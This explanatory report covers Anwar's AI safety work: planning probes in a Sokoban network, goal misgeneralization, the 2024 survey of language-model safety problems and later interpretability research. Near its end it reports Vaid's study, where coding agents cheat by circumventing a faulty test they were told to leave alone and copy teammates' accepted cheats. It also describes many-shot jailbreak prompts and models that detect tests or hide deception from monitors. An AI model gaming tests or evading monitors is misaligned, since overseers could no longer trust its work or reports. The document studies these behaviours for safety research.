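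The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 numbers for each square of the board. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict particular facts from those numbers. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and the other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either probe could also predict "never". The researchers knew the right answers because they had let each game run to its end.

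These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network already contained information about its future moves. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one.

A probe can also pick up information that a network holds but never uses. To test whether the apparent plans guided behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. If the network used these patterns to plan, it should take the long route. The table gives the percentage of 200 levels that the network solved by taking the long route,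 averaged over five sets of probes. For comparison, it also gives results for random patterns of similar strength.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent, probe patterns | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Redirect the agent, random patterns | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Redirect a box, probe patterns | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Redirect a box, random patterns | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

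Giving the agent extra computing time provided further evidence of planning. When the researchers held it still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 more passes through its layers, the plans they decoded predicted its later moves more accurately. Versions saved during training showed that the network began to solve more levels with extra time at about the stage when the researchers could first decode its plans.

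Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same type. They found that the plan can be read without a probe, because individual channels (one number per square) represent moves in particular directions. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that carry the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The weights between channels extend a route one square at a time, and a signal from an obstacle travels back along the route and cancels it. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 board.

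Taufeeque and colleagues also criticize the earlier probes for mixing the channels that carry the plan with others that only correlate with it. When they tried to change the agent's next action, using a probe for its movements worked 20.7% of the time, while using the movement channels worked 53.2% of the time. For box movements the gap was small, at 82.5% and 86.3% respectively. The criticism concerns exactly where the plan is stored and does not undermine the main finding.

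The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from different seeds. In Anwar's regression study, by contrast, the seed seemed to matter a great deal for the transformers. One possible reason for the difference is that the Sokoban network's design ties its internal numbers to squares on the board, which leaves fewer ways to store a route. The Sokoban work shows that training by reward alone can produce planning. Finding plans in a large language model is much harder because the model has no board, so researchers would first have to guess what its plans consist of.

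### Learning the wrong goal

Sokoban deducts 0.1 points for every move. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of this penalty in the network's stored plans. The network tends to take short routes because those are the first to connect a box to a target. A network's learned objective can therefore differ from the reward used to train it, though the difference was harmless in this case.

Goal misgeneralization is a harmful failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal the designer didn't intend. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the reward is entirely correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the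 cheese". Anwar is third of the seven authors.

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in one training maze in a thousand, and finding it is worth 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average, so training gives it little incentive to change. The researchers prove that whenever such mazes are rarer than the margin of error in training, a policy with the wrong goal can still be nearly optimal during training. It may fail badly if the cheese moves afterward.

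Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible score in a situation and the score the agent gets. An adversary picks the mazes with the highest regret, instead of the mazes being sampled at random. For the corner-seeking mouse, these are mazes with the cheese somewhere else, where its regret can reach 1. The researchers prove that if training brings the worst-case regret to within a small margin of the minimum, the agent's average score in any mix of the available mazes will be within the same margin of the best possible. The proof assumes that the adversary can find or build the revealing mazes and that the reward in them is correct.

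They tested this in three small grid worlds. With random sampling, agents learned the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of training in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The strongest method, which edits levels and uses the best possible score for each, succeeded in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

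Outside small mazes, researchers usually don't know the best possible score. In an environment where the agent collects keys to open chests, the same level-editing method did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate that score from the agent's past attempts. This is the main obstacle to using the method on large models, because the best possible answer to an open-ended request is even harder to know. *SPADE* (2026) avoids this problem for language models by estimating regret as the difference between a model's score with a hint and its score without one. But *SPADE* is meant to improve reasoning, and a hint that helps a model solve a task would not necessarily expose a wrong goal.

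## The 2024 survey of safety problems in language models

Anwar's experiments mostly use networks small enough to study closely, so it is hard to say how far his findings apply to commercial language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out what researchers would need to learn before they could give good evidence that such a model is safe. The survey came out in April 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, published it that September. It has about 100 pages of main text and poses more than 200 research questions.

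The paper lists 14 of Anwar's 41 co-authors as major contributors and 16, including Krueger and Bengio, as advisers. In a post of 6 June 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Krueger wrote that Anwar "conceived and led the project" and did much of the research, writing and editing. Krueger also called him a second-year PhD student, which suggests that Anwar started at Cambridge in autumn 2022, somewhat later than his fellowship date implies.

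The survey is written mainly for researchers new to the field, with about the knowledge of a first-year graduate student in machine learning. Each research question is meant to be roughly the size of a dissertation. The survey was partly a response to the worry that useful research on language models now takes more money and computing power than universities have. Anwar and colleagues think academics can still contribute a lot to safety research.

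### What the survey means by safe

In the survey, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its developer intends. It is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to "unplanned, undesirable harms", so an aligned system may still be unsafe. Assurance is any way of providing evidence of alignment or safety, such as test results, an explanation of the model's internal workings, or proof that the developer followed responsible practices.

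Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest drug doses. If the model tries to give the right dose but sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, it is aligned but unsafe. It becomes safer if a pharmacist checks every dose, because the definition of safety covers how people use a system as well as what the system does. If the model has never made a mistake but nobody has tested it, the hospital has a safe model but no assurance that it is safe.

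Alignment can also make a system more dangerous if the developer wants to do harm. The survey's definition of safety leaves out intentional harm, even though malicious use is one of the 18 problems it lists.

Anwar and colleagues called a problem foundational if it would be very hard to assure safety without solving it. They prioritized foundational problems that are not speculative, that researchers can start on now, and that matter for current or forthcoming models. These choices involve judgement, and another group could reasonably have drawn up a different list.

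### The 18 problems

The table describes the problems in plain words. Pretraining is a model's first training, on huge amounts of text, and finetuning is the later training that adapts the model for use.

| Group | Problem | What is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | In-context learning | How a model learns from its prompt |
| | Capabilities | What it means for a model to be able to do something, and how to test for it |
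| | Scale | Which abilities a larger model will have |
| | Reasoning | How models reason, and which of their limits will last |
| | Agents | How to control and monitor models that act with little supervision |
| | Groups of agents | Whether agents that are safe alone are safe together |
| | Trade-offs | How much performance safety costs |
| Development and deployment | Pretraining | How to keep models from learning harmful things from their training text |
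| | Finetuning | How to remove unwanted abilities instead of just hiding them |
| | Evaluation | How to get test results that don't depend on wording or on leaked questions |
| | Interpretability | How to explain a model's behaviour accurately |
| | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | How to stop people from writing inputs that get around a model's restrictions |
| | Poisoning and backdoors | How to stop attackers from planting behaviour through training data |
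| Sociotechnical | Values | Whose values a model should follow |
| | Malicious use | How to prevent uses such as cyberattacks and mass surveillance |
| | Trustworthiness | How to deal with bias, uneven performance and users who rely on models too much |
| | Economic effects | How to handle job losses and rising inequality |
| | Governance | Which rules and institutions would work |

People's instructions to an agent usually leave out things that it shouldn't change or damage. One suggestion in the survey's part on agents is to adapt methods that learn these unstated limits from demonstrations, like the one from Anwar's earlier research in Lahore.

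### Learning from the prompt

Developers can test a model before release, but users then write prompts that no developer has seen, and the model can learn from them. An attacker might fill a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering dangerous questions. The model may pick up the pattern and answer the next dangerous question. Until researchers understand how this learning works, they can't predict what a model might learn to do after release.

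There are two main explanations. One is that the model recognises a kind of task it met in training. Given "chat: cat, chien: dog", it identifies the task as translation from French and uses an ability it already has. The other, called mesa-optimization, is that training has produced a learning algorithm inside the network, and that this algorithm works out a new rule from the examples in each prompt.

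Anwar and colleagues consider both explanations incomplete. The first so far covers only learning from worked examples, although models also learn from feedback. The second is supported by good evidence that transformers can run something like gradient descent on simple statistical problems, but there is much less evidence that training on ordinary text leads them to do so.

The worst case for safety would be a model that could do anything if prompted the right way. Aleksandar Petrov, one of the survey's co-authors, had shown with others that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function given a suitable prompt. If real models were like this, no amount of safety training could rule out jailbreaks. But the proof uses hand-chosen weights and unrealistically long prompts, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce such a model.

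Eight research questions follow, including which simplified settings would "better mirror the real-world structure of language modeling" and still be manageable. Anwar and colleagues warn that linear regression is too simple and that findings from it may not transfer to real language models. Anwar used linear regression in his own study of in-context learning later the same year, so his results are open to the same objection.

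### Why interpretability falls short

Behavioural tests cover only situations that testers thought of. Anwar and colleagues therefore want ways to check the reasoning behind the behaviour, but they argue that every existing method has problems that limit its use for assurance.

To make the task manageable, researchers have to make assumptions about how networks store information, and these may be wrong. Many early studies assumed that each neuron represents one thing, but researchers later found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Networks may also use concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, uses chess ideas that are absent from human games. Researchers extracted some of these and taught them to expert players, who struggled when an idea clashed with their existing sense of good play.

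An explanation can also be convincing but false. Researchers later proved that two popular methods for showing which parts of an input influenced a model can do no better than random guessing. A model's own explanations can be misleading too. Miles Turpin, another co-author, and his colleagues found that when a user hints at a wrong answer, the model's explanation may support that answer without mentioning the hint.

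Even a good method could stop working once developers train against it. If they train a model until their tool no longer detects deception, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may deceive in a way the tool misses.

In 2024, researchers could explain more than 95% of the variation in a model's behaviour only on toy problems, such as modular arithmetic. This is a strong argument against relying on interpretability to show that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against using it at all, because it can reveal real problems even if it can't rule out others.

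### Competitive pressure

The part on governance treats safe development as a collective action problem, in which the choice that is best for each party leaves everyone worse off. In a made-up example, two companies each earn 8 if both spend an extra month on testing, and 5 if both skip it. If only one skips it, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Skipping pays better whatever the other company does, so both skip it and earn 5 instead of 8.

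Real companies can also raise the normal level of risk over time, as one takes a risk to get ahead and the others take similar risks to keep up. Anwar and colleagues suggest laws or treaties that require safe practices, outside audits to check compliance, and better mathematical models of such races, since the existing ones rest on simplifying assumptions.

Nobody would gain by skipping safety tests if the tested product were also the better product. The governance problem is therefore linked to the technical problem of trade-offs between safety and performance, and research on safety methods that sacrifice less performance could also ease the race.

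### What the survey leaves out

Anwar and colleagues state that their list is incomplete. They chose imminent and fairly undisputed problems over speculative ones, and considered only systems based on language models. They also left out whole research areas, including cooperative AI, which Anwar had named as one of his interests in 2022. Thirteen of the 18 problems are purely technical, and the discussion of governance focuses more on the United States, Europe and China. They expected progress in AI to solve some problems, change others and create new ones.

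Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, covers fewer subjects than the survey and concentrates on harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. It focuses on technical ways to prevent misuse and misalignment, while the survey gives much more space to jobs, education and regulation, and much less to catastrophe. DeepMind's agenda sets out one company's approach. Anwar and colleagues wanted to bring together directions from many researchers, and they criticised earlier company agendas for mostly promoting each company's own research.

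### The Alignment Forum post

Krueger and Anwar wrote the June 2024 post together, but Krueger published it under his own name and much of it uses "I", which makes it somewhat difficult to use as evidence of what Anwar thinks. They say the post may not reflect the views of the survey's other authors.

In their joint case for reading the survey, Krueger and Anwar write that safety researchers, especially junior ones, are clustering around a few topics. Their examples are mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a network), scalable oversight (helping people judge work that is too complex for them to check unaided) and jailbreaking. They argue that nobody knows in advance which research will prove useful, so they would like people to spread out more. In passages written as "we", they also ask for more work on removing unknown harmful abilities from models.

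The claim about clustering has some support. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a report on interviews about the field, interviewees were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' outputs, and governance research. The *Reverse engineering* page of Shallow Review, a yearly overview of technical AI safety, puts the number of full-time researchers trying to reverse-engineer networks at 100 to 200. Neither source shows that the field would do better if researchers were divided differently among topics. Clustering also has advantages that Krueger and Anwar don't weigh, since popular topics have more of the supervisors and shared tools that newcomers need.

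The remarks on interpretability are more clearly Krueger's. He writes, "I believe there is an unwarranted level of optimism around it", and adds that AI systems may not be interpretable even with the best imaginable tools. Anwar put his name to the post, but the survey is more reliable evidence of his own view, and it claims only that current methods can't provide assurance. He evidently didn't think interpretability was hopeless, because he later helped find plans inside the Sokoban network.

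Krueger also doubts the evidence that terrorists could use language models to build weapons of mass destruction. Anwar seems to share at least some of this doubt. He co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which found that studies of biological risk from AI were often speculative or used weak methods.

In the first of the post's two comments, a reader objects to the phrase "safety/performance trade-offs", thinking it would lead people to believe that developers know how to make a system safe if they accept worse performance. The reply, evidently by Krueger, defends the phrase for now and mentions a paperweight as an "AI system" that maximizes safety. The objection to the wording seems right to me, because there may be no known way to make a very capable model safe, even by accepting worse performance.

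### Interpretability since 2024

Two leading interpretability teams have since stopped treating a full understanding of neural networks as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, much as the survey would suggest.

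Anthropic's team changed course, but not because interpretability had become less useful. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Overseers therefore have more need to look inside them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

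Anwar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability tools were less useful in practice than other ways of discovering new properties of models. That now looks out of date, because Anthropic runs monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and its researchers use interpretability to investigate why models misbehaved. But Lindsey doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard, so the survey's narrower claim about assurance still holds.

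An influential example in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test means little if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Its outputs alone may not reveal whether it does, which is a good reason to examine its internal activity.

The best case for the more ambitious kind of interpretability comes from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Many researchers had explained neurons with several meanings by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. On that view, researchers must first separate these concepts, usually by training a second model to approximate the network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread its evidence.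 Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them became easy to interpret. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

Another Goodfire result supports the same conclusion. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the company found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. If a model relies on only a few neurons at any moment, there is much less to explain. The writer notes that nobody outside the big developers knows whether the methods work on those developers' private architectures, but expects at least some of the methods to transfer.

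Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the survey's concern about neurons with several meanings is much less serious than it looked in 2024. Knowing what each neuron responds to would still not explain how thousands of them combine to produce a decision, or stop a model from learning to evade a tool that developers train against.

### Cheating in groups of agents

Anwar and colleagues argued in the survey that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. This was mostly a prediction, because few people were running large teams of language-model agents in 2024. The survey gave several reasons for it. Agents that each pursue their own goal can leave everyone worse off, as in the race between companies. Agents built on the same model may share the same weaknesses. Agents can also learn from one another's messages, which may create feedback loops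 that testing a single agent would not reveal.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents to test how cheating spreads. The agents worked on programming problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. According to *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), a Newsroom America report on the study, the problems included a faulty automated test, which the agents were told not to circumvent but could report.

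Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. When shown an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

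Vaid's result strongly supports the survey's conclusion, since agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing cheating. It supports the survey's point about in-context learning better than its argument from game theory, because the agents copied what they saw and had no conflict of interests.

When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any cheating to copy, so better training of individual agents might prevent much of the problem. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, while other models were far more susceptible. It also reports that the researcher planted a cheat at the start of most experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in ordinary use.

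Anwar and colleagues suggested making agents more diverse so that they don't all fail the same way. The differences between models partly support that idea, although a mixed team would still need enough agents that resist copying. Vaid's results also suggest a simpler precaution, which is to keep rejected work out of the record other agents can read.
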